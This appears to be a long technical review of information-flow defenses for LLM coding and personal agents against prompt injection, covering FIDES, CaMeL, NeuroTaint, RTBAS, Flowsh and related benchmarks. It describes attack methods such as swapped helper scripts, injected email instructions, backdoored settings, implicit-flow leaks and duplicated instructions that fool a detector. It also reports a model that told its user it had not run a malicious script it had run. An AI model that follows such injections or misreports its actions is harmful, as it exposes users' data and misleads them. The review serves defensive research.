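The two upload commands are identical, so any fixed rule based only on the command returns the same verdict for both. If the verdict is "allow", the inventory leaks at step 3, and if it is "deny", the harmless report can't go out at step 1. A better pattern or a more intelligent reviewer wouldn't help if given only the same text. A fixed sandbox has the same problem, since the file name and destination are also the same.

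A checker could block the copy instead, but the user permits local work with the inventory, and the copy doesn't send data anywhere. It could also open the report before each upload and look for confidential content. That might work here, but it means checking more than the command, and the checker would have to recognize the inventory even if its form had changed.

Tether instead stores a label for each file. The inventory starts as *Sensitive* and every other file as *Public*. Copying a file gives the destination the source's label. The policy allows an upload only if the file's label is no more restrictive than *Public*. Tether writes this condition as σ(file) ⊑ Public, where σ(file) is the file's current label.

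| Step | Label of `report.txt` before | Condition for upload | Verdict | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | Public ⊑ Public holds | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over it | Public | Does not apply | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report again | Sensitive | Sensitive ⊑ Public fails | Deny | Sensitive |

The policy and the command are the same at steps 1 and 3, and only the stored label has changed. Files need their own labels because copying a file doesn't show its contents to the model. Nothing sensitive enters the context here, so a context label wouldn't have been enough. Kim and colleagues make the same point about shell commands in general.

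A log of past events is a weaker form of memory than a label. A rule that checks the log could handle the three commands above by refusing to upload any file into which an earlier command had copied the inventory. But if the agent copied the inventory to a temporary file and then copied that file over the report, the rule would have to look back one more step. According to *Tether*, monitors that keep a history but no labels have to reconstruct flows over a fixed number of steps. A label follows the data through any number of copies. Labels are also more precise than a ban on all uploads once the agent has accessed the inventory, because the agent can still upload an unrelated public file.

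All of this requires someone to mark the inventory as sensitive at the start and the checker to know that step 2 was a copy. A copy command is easy to recognize, but to learn what a script does, the checker has to read it first or watch it run.

### Reading a script too late

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents on finance, law and consulting tasks, in shared workspaces of 115 to 328 files. In one group of tests, the user asks the agent to run a helper script without knowing that an attacker has replaced it. On average, the attack succeeded in 84% of runs when the script could act immediately, and in 81% when it first needed information from the agent.

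In every comparison of script types, readable Python source had the lowest attack success rate or tied for it. In a related test, a planted note told GPT-5.6 Terra to run a script. The attack succeeded in one of five runs with source code, but in four of five with each of two kinds of compiled program. Each comparison used only five runs per model, so the exact rates mean little.

Some agents did inspect a script, but in a way that couldn't prevent the harm. Anthropic's Opus 5 issued the commands to run a helper and to analyze it in the same message. By the time it read the analysis and called it alarming, the helper had already downloaded and run another script. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 ran a helper early in its task and read the source much later. It then told the user it had not executed the hidden part, but the mailbox showed that the helper had already forwarded a verification email. OpenAI's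 GPT-6 Astra tried to read a compiled helper as text, got an error, and ran the helper in its next step.

Opus 5 received the same task as Sonnet 5, with a helper script of the same name. It read the script's source first, found that it did no calculation, and refused to run it. The attack failed, but Opus 5 also scored zero on the task.

Yang and colleagues conclude that an inspection protects the user only if its result can stop the run. A model that chooses when to inspect may choose badly, so the software around it would have to hold the script until the inspection finished and decide what to do if the inspection failed. Refusing every unreadable program would have stopped Astra, but it would also block a lot of ordinary software.

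Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model and attack only once, with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 at maximum reasoning effort but Astra at low effort, so the comparison between models is weak. The ordering mistakes are still clear from the recorded steps.

### Watching a script without remembering it

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) observes scripts while they run by putting the agent in an isolated virtual machine and recording the system calls of every process the agent starts. These records show which files a script opened and which servers it contacted, while the agent's own log shows only the command that started the script.

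The security test used *skills*, which are folders of instructions and helper scripts that give an agent knowledge about a type of task. Bühler and colleagues took five malicious scripts from Skill-Inject, an existing benchmark, one for each of five attack types: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. Codex did each task five times with an instruction to run the malicious script and five times without that instruction, for a total of 50 runs.

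AgentSpy raised no alert in the 25 runs without the instruction, even where the malicious script was still in the folder. A scanner that reads files might have flagged the script in those runs too, which would be a useful early warning or an unnecessary interruption, depending on whether anything ran it. In the 25 runs with the instruction, the agent carried out the attack 18 times, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those attacks. It raised no alert in the seven runs where the agent did not carry out the attack.

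AgentSpy's 78% detection rate comes from tests with one script per attack type, one agent, and a model chosen because earlier tests had found it vulnerable. AgentSpy detected every attack of four types and none of the fifth. It reports attacks but does not block them, so any theft it detected had already happened.

All four attacks that AgentSpy missed used the backdoor. Its script changed a setting inside the project folder, where the agent was allowed to write, and the change would do harm only when a later command used it. Each of AgentSpy's rules tests a single system call, and none of the calls broke a rule. Bühler and colleagues suggest adding a custom rule for such changes when the task gives no reason for them.

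AgentSpy missed the backdoor, although it could observe everything the script did, because it judged each event separately, much as a command filter judges each command. Someone could write a custom rule for this setting, but would need another for the next setting an attacker thought of. A label on the file recording that an untrusted script had changed it would still be there when the later command read the setting.

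## FIDES and CaMeL, which label tool results and tool calls

FIDES and CaMeL, two systems from 2025, brought information-flow control to LLM agents. Both label what tools return and check the labels before each tool call. Their tests used assistants with tools such as `read_emails` and `send_money`, where it is fairly clear what each tool reads and changes. A shell command can read and change almost anything, so both designs are much harder to apply to a coding agent.

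### How FIDES labels a conversation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a planner developed at Microsoft. A planner is the part of the agent's software that decides, after each message, whether to query the model, call a tool or answer the user.

Every message and tool result has a label with an integrity part and a confidentiality part. The user's request and the developer's standing instructions normally start as trusted and public. Tools label their results based on the data they read. They can label each field separately, so an email's body may be untrusted while its timestamp is trusted.

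The model's output gets the context label, because FIDES doesn't try to work out which parts of the context influenced the model. When the model calls a tool, FIDES computes one label for the result and for everything the tool may have written:

label of the call ⊔ labels of the arguments ⊔ labels of everything the tool may read

These rules alone give what Costa and colleagues call the basic planner with taint tracking, which over-taints badly.

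FIDES also depends on its starting labels. If the agent's software adds a planted `AGENTS.md` to the standing instructions, the file starts out trusted, and nothing later in FIDES would correct that label.

### Variables and the quarantined model

FIDES reduces over-tainting by hiding data from the model. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the context label stays the same. The model can use the name as an argument in a later tool call, and FIDES substitutes the contents just before the call.

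Suppose the user asks the agent to send their top three emails to a colleague on Slack. The model calls `read_emails`, receives the name `#read_emails_0`, and calls `send_message` with that name as the message. The untrusted text ends up in the message, but it doesn't influence whether the message is sent or who receives it.

If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES uses a *quarantined model* for this, which is a second model with no tools. The idea comes from Simon Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern. The main model sends the quarantined model a question and the names of some variables. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable and labels it with the join of the context label and the labels of those variables.

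An injected instruction can still corrupt the answer, for example by making the summary empty. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a more serious attack on agents that separate the models but don't check labels. The quarantined model is supposed to draft a reply to an email, but an injection makes it quote the user's notes, and the agent sends the reply. A label on the notes would carry over to the reply, so a check before sending could block it.

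The main model sometimes needs information from untrusted text to choose the next step. For example, the user may ask for a calendar entry if any email proposes a meeting. FIDES has a tool that reveals a variable to the main model, but using it normally makes the context untrusted. To limit the damage, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list of choices, and record that restriction in the label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email and reject free text from the same email.

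Costa and colleagues reason that a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an injection. The answer can't contain instructions, but an attacker who controls it can still decide whether the meeting goes into the calendar. They did not include this feature in their tests.

### Two policies, either of which can be enough

FIDES allows a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and it lets data go only to people allowed to read it. Kim and colleagues' later system has the same two policies.

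Costa and colleagues adjusted both policies for their experiments. The integrity check covered the decision to make the call but not its arguments, since otherwise the agent couldn't forward a stranger's email even when the user asked it to. The confidentiality check also rejected messages that contained an untrusted link, because an attacker can use a link to leak data.

Some actions, such as sending an email or a chat message, need to satisfy only one of the two policies, as in the earlier example of the contract for a new client. FIDES checks confidentiality first, and if that check fails, it checks whether the decision came from a trusted context. Security researchers call this *robust declassification*, which means that an attacker's data can't cause a secret to be released, but the user can still choose to release one.

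This rule lets through some actions that an attacker caused. After reading a malicious web page, the agent can still post a message to a Slack channel if the channel's members are allowed to read the contents and the message contains no untrusted link. The message leaks nothing, but it could mislead colleagues who think the user wrote it. FIDES always requires a trusted context for payments, password changes and file deletions. Adding people to a calendar event must satisfy both policies.

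### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Newer models have long overtaken both, so the comparison between planners is now more useful than the scores.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against the basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either. The benchmark's scorer counted three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. The scorer can count an attack as successful when the agent attempts a tool call, even if the policy blocks it.

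The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. No attack could therefore arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. A real deployment wouldn't have a list of the fields that attacks use.

The table gives the percentage of user tasks that o1 completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
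|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| Average of the four | 84 | 44 | 61 |

In the paper's main result, FIDES completes 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with the same policy checks, which the paper states as 16% more. FIDES completes about 23 points fewer than an unprotected agent. Working with variables accounts for about 6 of those points, and the policy checks account for the rest.

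Many of the failures with GPT-4o were by design. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Coding agents also routinely follow instructions in files, as Claude Code did with the setup notes in 0DIN's repository. FIDES would probably have stopped that attack, but it would probably also block the setup of many harmless projects.

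Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. One task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted descriptions of the transactions but left the amounts and dates visible. GPT-4o judged a large payment suspicious from those details and changed the password without looking at the descriptions. This broke no policy, but the agent acted on less information than the user would have expected.

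### CaMeL's plan and interpreter

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti and colleagues. It too has a main model that calls tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. The difference is that CaMeL's main model writes a whole program before it has any tool results, whereas the model in FIDES chooses one step at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works:

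1. The main model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in restricted Python.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.

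Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in their latest email. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the account number and amount, and calls `send_money`. An injected instruction in the email can't add a second payment, because the program is already written, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. The tags show that the number came from the email, so a policy can refuse to pay an account that a stranger supplied.

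The approach works best when the request determines the steps. A program can include branches, but the main model has to write them in advance. When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, usually neither the developer nor the model can predict what the error will be or which files it will involve.

### CaMeL's results

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defenses, including removing unneeded tools and marking untrusted text for the model, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

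A more recent test found a larger drop in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with policy checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 and 18. With only 16 distinct tasks, each completion rate has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, but the drop is large for both models.

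The checks prevented few attacks. With checks off, 1 of 240 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.2 and 4 of 382 with MiMo-v2.5. With checks on, none of 588 succeeded. Writing the plan in advance therefore provided nearly all of the protection on this benchmark. Attacks that change a value inside the plan, such as the account number above, would test the checks better.

In *ToolFence*'s (2026) tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL is also significantly slower than defenses that only adjust the prompt or filter text, because its main model has to write programs that are typically longer than an ordinary tool call.

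### A shell command as a single tool

To compute labels, FIDES requires a description of what each tool may read and write. A developer can write this once for `send_email`, but no fixed description is useful for a shell tool, because what the tool reads and writes depends on the command.

In an example from *Tether*, the agent runs three commands that upload a report, copy a confidential inventory over it, and upload it again. If the developer declares that the shell tool may read and write every file, the inventory's label then applies to the result of every command and to every file on the disk, so the harmless report is soon as restricted as the inventory. If the developer instead declares that the tool affects only its printed output, the report keeps its public label after the copy, which prints nothing, and the second upload leaks the inventory.

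CaMeL has a similar problem. Its interpreter can track values through its own Python program, but if that program calls a shell tool, the interpreter has only the command and the returned text, with no record of what happened in between. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note more generally that a single agent action can have effects across several tools and services, and that checks on tool calls may miss some of these paths. The evaluations of Argus and ActPlane, two kernel-level systems discussed below, include tests of CaMeL and FIDES on tasks of this kind.

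*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a later agent with a main model, a quarantined model and a rule for terminals. The agent trusts the terminal until the terminal shows a command that prints content the user did not write, for example by downloading a page, opening an unknown file or running code typed directly into the command. This is more practical than distrusting every command, but the agent still has to recognize when a command prints such content, which is difficult when an ordinary build command starts a script that downloads it.

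### Leaks at the edge of the tracking

Garby and colleagues argue that the guarantees of flow tracking cover only the flows it tracks, and that it rarely tracks them all. They found two gaps in CaMeL that are unrelated to shells.

One is a version of the implicit flow that Denning described in 1976. CaMeL blocks an email if the program sends it inside a branch that depends on a secret bank balance. But the program can use two extra variables, `tmp` and `rich`, which both start as true and public:

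1. If the balance is above a threshold, set `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is true, send an email.

If the balance is high, step 1 sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. The assignment in step 2 doesn't run, so `rich` is still true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, the assignment in step 1 doesn't run, so `tmp` is still public, step 2 sets `rich` to false, and no email goes out. Either way, the recipient learns whether the balance is high. CaMeL misses this leak because it raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes.

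The example disproves a strict guarantee, but it would be hard to exploit from a web page, because CaMeL's main model writes the program from the user's request.

The other gap is in the loop that requests a new program when one fails. This loop is ordinary Python outside the interpreter, so CaMeL doesn't track what flows through it. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attempt can leak one bit. One bit is usually tolerable, but repeated attempts can leak the whole secret one bit at a time. Error messages also pass from a failed attempt to the next. CaMeL censors them to reduce the risk, but this provides no formal guarantee.

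Garby and colleagues argue that FIDES's exceptions are hard to audit. If a policy accepts a yes-or-no answer derived from untrusted text, a reviewer looking at one run can't tell whether the answer was the intended exception or a real leak.

Their remedy is LLMbda, a small programming language in which the entire agent runs, including its retry loop. Every value and every conversation with the model has a label, and every step of execution passes the labels on. LLMbda stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret, which rules out the trick with the skipped branch. A program can also open a separate, empty conversation to read untrusted text, so the quarantined model no longer has to be a fixed part of the design. To mark untrusted data as trusted, the program must use an explicit `endorse` command, which a reviewer can find in the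 code.

Garby and colleagues proved, with the proof checker Lean, that a result can depend only on inputs whose labels may flow to its own label, although whether the program finishes can still depend on other inputs. If two runs start from states that differ only in their secrets, and fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, the statistical distance between what an observer could see in each is at most (d₁ + d₂)/2, which is zero when both always finish. They also proved that using `endorse` on untrusted data can't expose secrets. The proofs apply to the same interpreter that calls the model, so there is no untracked outer layer like the one that caused CaMeL's second leak.

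Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. Randori first tests its program in a simulated world with harmless data, so a failed attempt can't taint the next one.

The comparison favors Randori in some ways because Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and its model can write endorsements into the program before seeing any outside data. Without that option, the share of completed tasks fell by 10 and 12.5 points for two of the models. Much of the gain over CaMeL may therefore come from deciding in advance to trust certain data. This is reasonable when the user's task requires it, but dangerous if the model endorses too much.

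LLMbda doesn't solve the shell problem either. Randori's banking tools are functions written in LLMbda that act on a simulated account, so the tracking covers them completely. A real shell would run outside the language, so someone would have to decide how to label its output and the files it changed, and the proof would depend on those labels being right.

### Hiding untrusted text in files

FIDES keeps its variables in the planner's memory. If a command writes a variable's contents to a file, a later session may read the file as plain text. SNU CompSec's *DualView* introduces a defense against this for personal agents such as OpenClaw, which browse the web, run commands and write to the user's files.

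DualView gives the agent a view of the environment with symbols in place of untrusted text, while the user sees the original. This extends FIDES's variables to files, so a forum post that the agent saved yesterday can still appear to it as a symbol today. When the agent runs a command, a program such as a compiler or a search tool needs the real text. The software therefore has to determine which view each program gets and whether its output should also appear as symbols.

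*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a much simpler design that would be easier to add to existing agent software. A Python wrapper called `TaintedString` would track a string's origin through operations such as joining and slicing. A check at each tool call would raise an error if an argument came from an untrusted source and had not gone through an approved cleaning step. Munirathinam presents this as a proposal and has not tested it.

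The wrapper would track text that the agent's own code copies from a web page into a tool call. But the record would be lost when a program saved the string as an ordinary text file. It would also be lost when a model read the string and wrote its own command, unless the software attached a new record to the model's output.

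## Ghost in the Agent, which tracks influence through the language model

A model that has read a web page can quote it, paraphrase it, or act differently because of it. A tracker that searches for copied text catches only the quotation. The strict alternative is a context label, as in FIDES. Kim and colleagues similarly give each shell command the combined label of all its inputs. This strict approach is safe if the starting labels are right, but the FIDES tests showed that it blocks a lot of useful work.

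*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and suggests two ways to make it more precise. One is to give each output graded labels that record how much it carries from each input. The other is to remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change.

*Ghost in the Agent*, published in April 2026, combines these ideas in a system called NeuroTaint. After an agent's run, NeuroTaint examines the log and reports which untrusted inputs contributed to which sensitive actions. The report can explain an attack but comes too late to stop it.

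### Taint as causal contribution

Cai, Wen and colleagues model a run as a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, each consisting of a tool, its arguments and its result. They treat whole tools as sources, such as `web_search` and `read_email`, or sinks, such as `send_email` and `execute_code`. The user can change both lists in a policy file.

A taint label ⟨id, t, σ⟩ records the source event, its time, and a confidence score σ between 0 and 1. With this label, unlike a plain "untrusted" one, an auditor can see which page or email to look at.

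Taint passes from one piece of data to another if the first causally contributes to the second. Cai and colleagues call this influence explicit if some of the source's content is still present, even in different words. They call it implicit if the source only affects which action the agent takes. Under their definition of implicit influence, the agent would have skipped the sink or called it with different arguments if neutral text had replaced the source's result.

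Cai and colleagues add a third class for flows that pass through stored memory or from one session to another. This class describes the route the taint takes, so it overlaps with the other two.

### How NeuroTaint decides

NeuroTaint builds a graph with a node for each tool call and edges that carry the taint labels. When the agent saves text with a memory tool, NeuroTaint stores the labels next to that text. It writes the whole graph to disk when the session ends. If a later session retrieves the saved text, it also gets the labels. NeuroTaint doesn't report retrieval alone, because the agent may never use the text for anything sensitive.

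When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint compares the arguments with every source text that the graph connects to that call. It runs the cheapest test first:

1. It looks for a random marker that it added to the source's result during the run.
2. It finds the longest common subsequence of the two texts and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
3. It converts both texts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures their similarity. The threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
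4. It splits the source into short chunks and compares each one separately, because a single planted sentence barely affects the embedding of a long page.

If all four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint uses a second model as a judge. The judge gets the agent's history and a copy in which a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source's result. It predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call. If it predicts that the agent would not have, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow and uses the judge's stated confidence as the score. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this score is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the judge is right nine times out of ten.

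The judge considers one source at a time, so NeuroTaint can miss an instruction that appears on two pages. If either page is removed, the other remains, so the judge would be correct to say that the agent would still have acted, and NeuroTaint clears both pages. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that duplicated content defeats any method that removes one copy at a time. An attacker could exploit this by planting the instruction twice.

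Cai and colleagues' main example of implicit influence is also less convincing than it first appears. A poisoned search result tells the agent to upload its findings to an outside address before running any code, and the agent calls an upload tool instead of the code runner. They write that such attacks leave "no data footprint" at the sink, but the call contains the upload address from the search result, so a simple search for that address would have found the connection.

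### A trace across two sessions

One of the published traces uses Mem0, a program that gives agents long-term memory:

1. The agent reads a document containing a confidential forecast that revenue from "Project Atlas" will be $84.6 million. NeuroTaint labels the text with its source.
2. The agent saves the forecast by calling `store_in_memory`. NeuroTaint saves the label with it, and the session ends.
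3. Three days later, the user asks for an operations report. NeuroTaint reloads its graph, and the agent retrieves the note, which still has its label.
4. The agent calls `write_report` with text that includes the $84.6 million figure. The wording is different, but the content is still recognizable, so NeuroTaint reports a path from the original document to the report.

A tracker that discarded its labels after the first session could not connect the report to the document. The trace doesn't establish that anything went wrong, because the user may have wanted the forecast in an internal report. NeuroTaint therefore reports the flow and lets a person decide whether it was a problem.

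### Results on TaintBench

Existing benchmarks record whether an agent did something unsafe, not whether a source influenced a sink, so Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, with 20 scenarios in each of 20 agent frameworks. Half of the 400 scenarios contain a flow from source to sink. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and ran each scenario five times. Cai and colleagues counted a scenario as flagged if the detector flagged at least three runs. For comparison, they ran a version of FIDES with the same lists of sources and sinks.

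NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows (93.5%) and raised 16 false alarms in the 200 scenarios without a flow (8%). FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, which is no better than random guessing.

| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flow present** | | | |
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
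| Influence on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| **No flow** | | | |
| Source and sink both used, but unconnected | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Output on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output the model could write from general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output was merely on the same topic as the source. These scenarios make up only 7% of those without a flow, but agents usually write about what they have been reading about, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use could be much higher than 8%.

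The false-alarm rate may be too low for another reason. Cai and colleagues write that "safe-control policies" used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95. If this means that the harmless scenarios had their own setting, NeuroTaint had an advantage that it wouldn't have in practice, where nobody knows in advance which runs are harmless.

The comparison with FIDES is hard to accept as a test of FIDES. With Costa and colleagues' context label, FIDES should mark every action that follows an untrusted result in a session, including actions that the result influenced without leaving any text behind. The version tested here missed 23 of the 40 implicit flows. It flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That looks more like a problem with how Cai and colleagues connected FIDES to the frameworks than a limit of context labels.

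On two benchmarks that other researchers built, the systems performed almost identically. Both detected more than 98% of the unsafe cases in InjecAgent. On a subset of ToolEmu, both detected 97.4%, and about 38% of their alarms were false.

Cai and colleagues also tested stronger models as the agent. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint flagged 54.7% of the scenarios designed to contain a flow. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model often refused to follow the planted text, so there was sometimes no flow to find. TaintBench labels each scenario by what should happen, so a run in which the agent ignored the attack still counts as a miss. The 54.7% is therefore a poor measure of how well NeuroTaint detects flows that do occur.

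The audit takes an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each query to the judge uses about 457 tokens. A second review can remove most of the false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 decided which of the 203 flagged flows were unsafe enough to block, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. GPT-4.1 mini also dismissed the false alarms but kept only 126 real flows.

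### Running the model again without the untrusted text

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) also estimates which inputs mattered, but doesn't rely on the estimate for security. In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A search returns one trusted and one untrusted source, each with a population figure. The trusted source is enough to answer the question, so the answer doesn't need to be labeled untrusted.

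Their method, called permissive propagation, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full set of documents, C, to get an answer y.
2. Choose a less restrictive label L′, and let C′ be the documents that this label permits.
3. Measure how well the model predicts y from C′ alone. Accept L′ if U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ λ. Here U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds the text, and λ is a tolerance chosen in advance.
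4. Run the model again on C′ alone, and return the new answer with the label L′.

The last step provides the guarantee because it generates a new answer without the documents the system judged irrelevant. A planted instruction might cause the system to wrongly drop an untrusted page, which can make the answer worse, but the page can't directly influence an answer generated without it. A small leak remains because the choice of label depends on all the documents. For example, if the system drops a secret document, an observer learns that the answer didn't need it.

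Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 agent conversations with Meta's Llama 2 models. In 20 of these, the agent could have answered without the untrusted document. The method found the better label in 17 of the 20 with the 7-billion-parameter model and in 19 with the 70-billion-parameter one. Asking the model which documents it had used found the better label in 9 and 16, respectively. The paper's headline figure of 85% comes from these 20 conversations. In a larger test on news articles, a better label was possible for 647 questions, and the method found it for 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one.

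An attacker can still interfere by adding distracting text that keeps the system from finding a better label. The agent then does less for the user, but the attacker gains no control over it.

### RTBAS and the relevant context

In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the next step seems to need. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts and hides every part of the conversation whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The model then chooses its final tool call based on what remains. If the policy doesn't allow that call under the joined label, RTBAS prompts the user to confirm it.

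Suppose the user asks the agent to find a recipe and buy the ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted web page, so the screener includes the page and RTBAS asks the user to confirm before the agent buys anything. If the user's next request has nothing to do with the recipe, RTBAS can hide the page and skip the confirmation.

The screener can be a language model or a small neural network that uses *attention*, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. If the screener selects too little, the agent's model lacks information it needs, and if it selects too much, the user gets unnecessary prompts. Zhong and colleagues argue that neither mistake compromises security, because the model never sees text with a more restrictive label than the one RTBAS checks. That is true of the labels, but unnecessary prompts carry their own risk. Anthropic's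 test showed that people who see many prompts refuse fewer dangerous commands.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One other attack was in text labeled as trusted, so RTBAS didn't track it. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention-based one. Completion fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22% and 33%, because many require the agent to read a website and act on its contents. The test skipped every call that needed confirmation, so the agent would complete more tasks if a user approved the legitimate ones.

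Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tests of accidental privacy leaks. Asking before every tool call led to unnecessary prompts in 11 of them, compared with three for the language-model screener and six for the attention-based one. In four tests each, the screeners also hid private data that the task needed. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the time and tokens used.

Zhong and colleagues estimate that Siddiqui and colleagues' method needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of labels. The estimate applies to complicated schemes in which many labels can't be ranked against each other. With only trusted and untrusted labels, the search has one smaller set of documents to try.

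### Whether an estimate can support a guarantee

A mathematical measure of influence might be more dependable than the opinion of NeuroTaint's judge. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence in bits by making small random changes to the model's internal representation of a passage and calculating how much the next token reveals about them. In its example, an applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend hiring the applicant. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's own criteria.

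Štorek and colleagues proved that, under some regularity assumptions, their measure doesn't underestimate the effect of sufficiently small changes. The proof doesn't cover replacing an attacker's instruction with harmless text, which is a large change. Xu and colleagues proved that a passage can determine the output even when small changes to it have almost no effect. If a passage raises the probability of the chosen token to nearly 1, a slight change to the passage leaves it near 1. The measured sensitivity shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1.

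Xu and colleagues' own system, Sightline, uses attention to estimate which inputs influenced the output, with a stated error rate. It learns from labeled examples, then sets its threshold using separate examples in which the input did influence the output. With 999 of these and a target miss rate of 1%, Sightline sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new case from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

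With this setting, Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels in tests on four small open models, using prompts from code repositories that weren't in its training data. However, the 1% is an average over cases that resemble the calibration data. An attacker can deliberately write text that doesn't resemble it, and can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

How a system uses the influence estimate therefore matters most. NeuroTaint, GIF and Sightline estimate what influenced an output that the model produced after reading everything. If a system removes a label based on that estimate, a mistake can let an attack through, so the objection that a score gives no guarantee is correct. The objection applies much less to RTBAS and permissive propagation, which use the estimate to choose what the model reads and then label the result strictly. Costa and colleagues note that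 FIDES could use permissive propagation too, though they didn't test it.

The claim that strict marking makes agents unusable is only partly right. In Xu and colleagues' data, 12–14% of the inputs to a single model call had no effect on the output, so a strict label is usually accurate for one call. Strict labels are probably less accurate in long agent sessions, because old material stays in the context after the agent has finished with it. Hiding that material helps. But when the task depends on an untrusted page, as in the Slack tests, a correct estimate of influence confirms that the page mattered, and someone still has to decide whether to trust it.

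All these methods also depend on knowing what went into the model and what came out of each tool. RTBAS can hide a web page from the model, but if the agent has saved the page to disk, a script can still read it. NeuroTaint can keep a label through `store_in_memory`, which it recognizes as a memory tool. But when the agent runs a script through `execute_code`, the log shows one call and its result, and may not show which files the script read or changed.

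## Flowsh, a shell that keeps labels on files

Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, replaces the agent's ordinary shell with one that records which files a command opened and which servers it contacted. Flowsh runs each command in confinement instead of trying to predict what it will do. It derives a label from all the command's inputs and checks that label before any change reaches the user's files or any request reaches a server.

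### One command from start to finish

The prototype runs on Ubuntu Linux, and the researchers connected it to an agent built with GitHub's Copilot software. A shell command goes through six steps:

1. The agent's software gives Flowsh the command and the current context label.
2. Flowsh starts the command in a new sandbox. Programs inside can't communicate with programs outside, and their only route to the network is a proxy that Flowsh controls.
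3. An eBPF monitor in the kernel records each file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading or executes.
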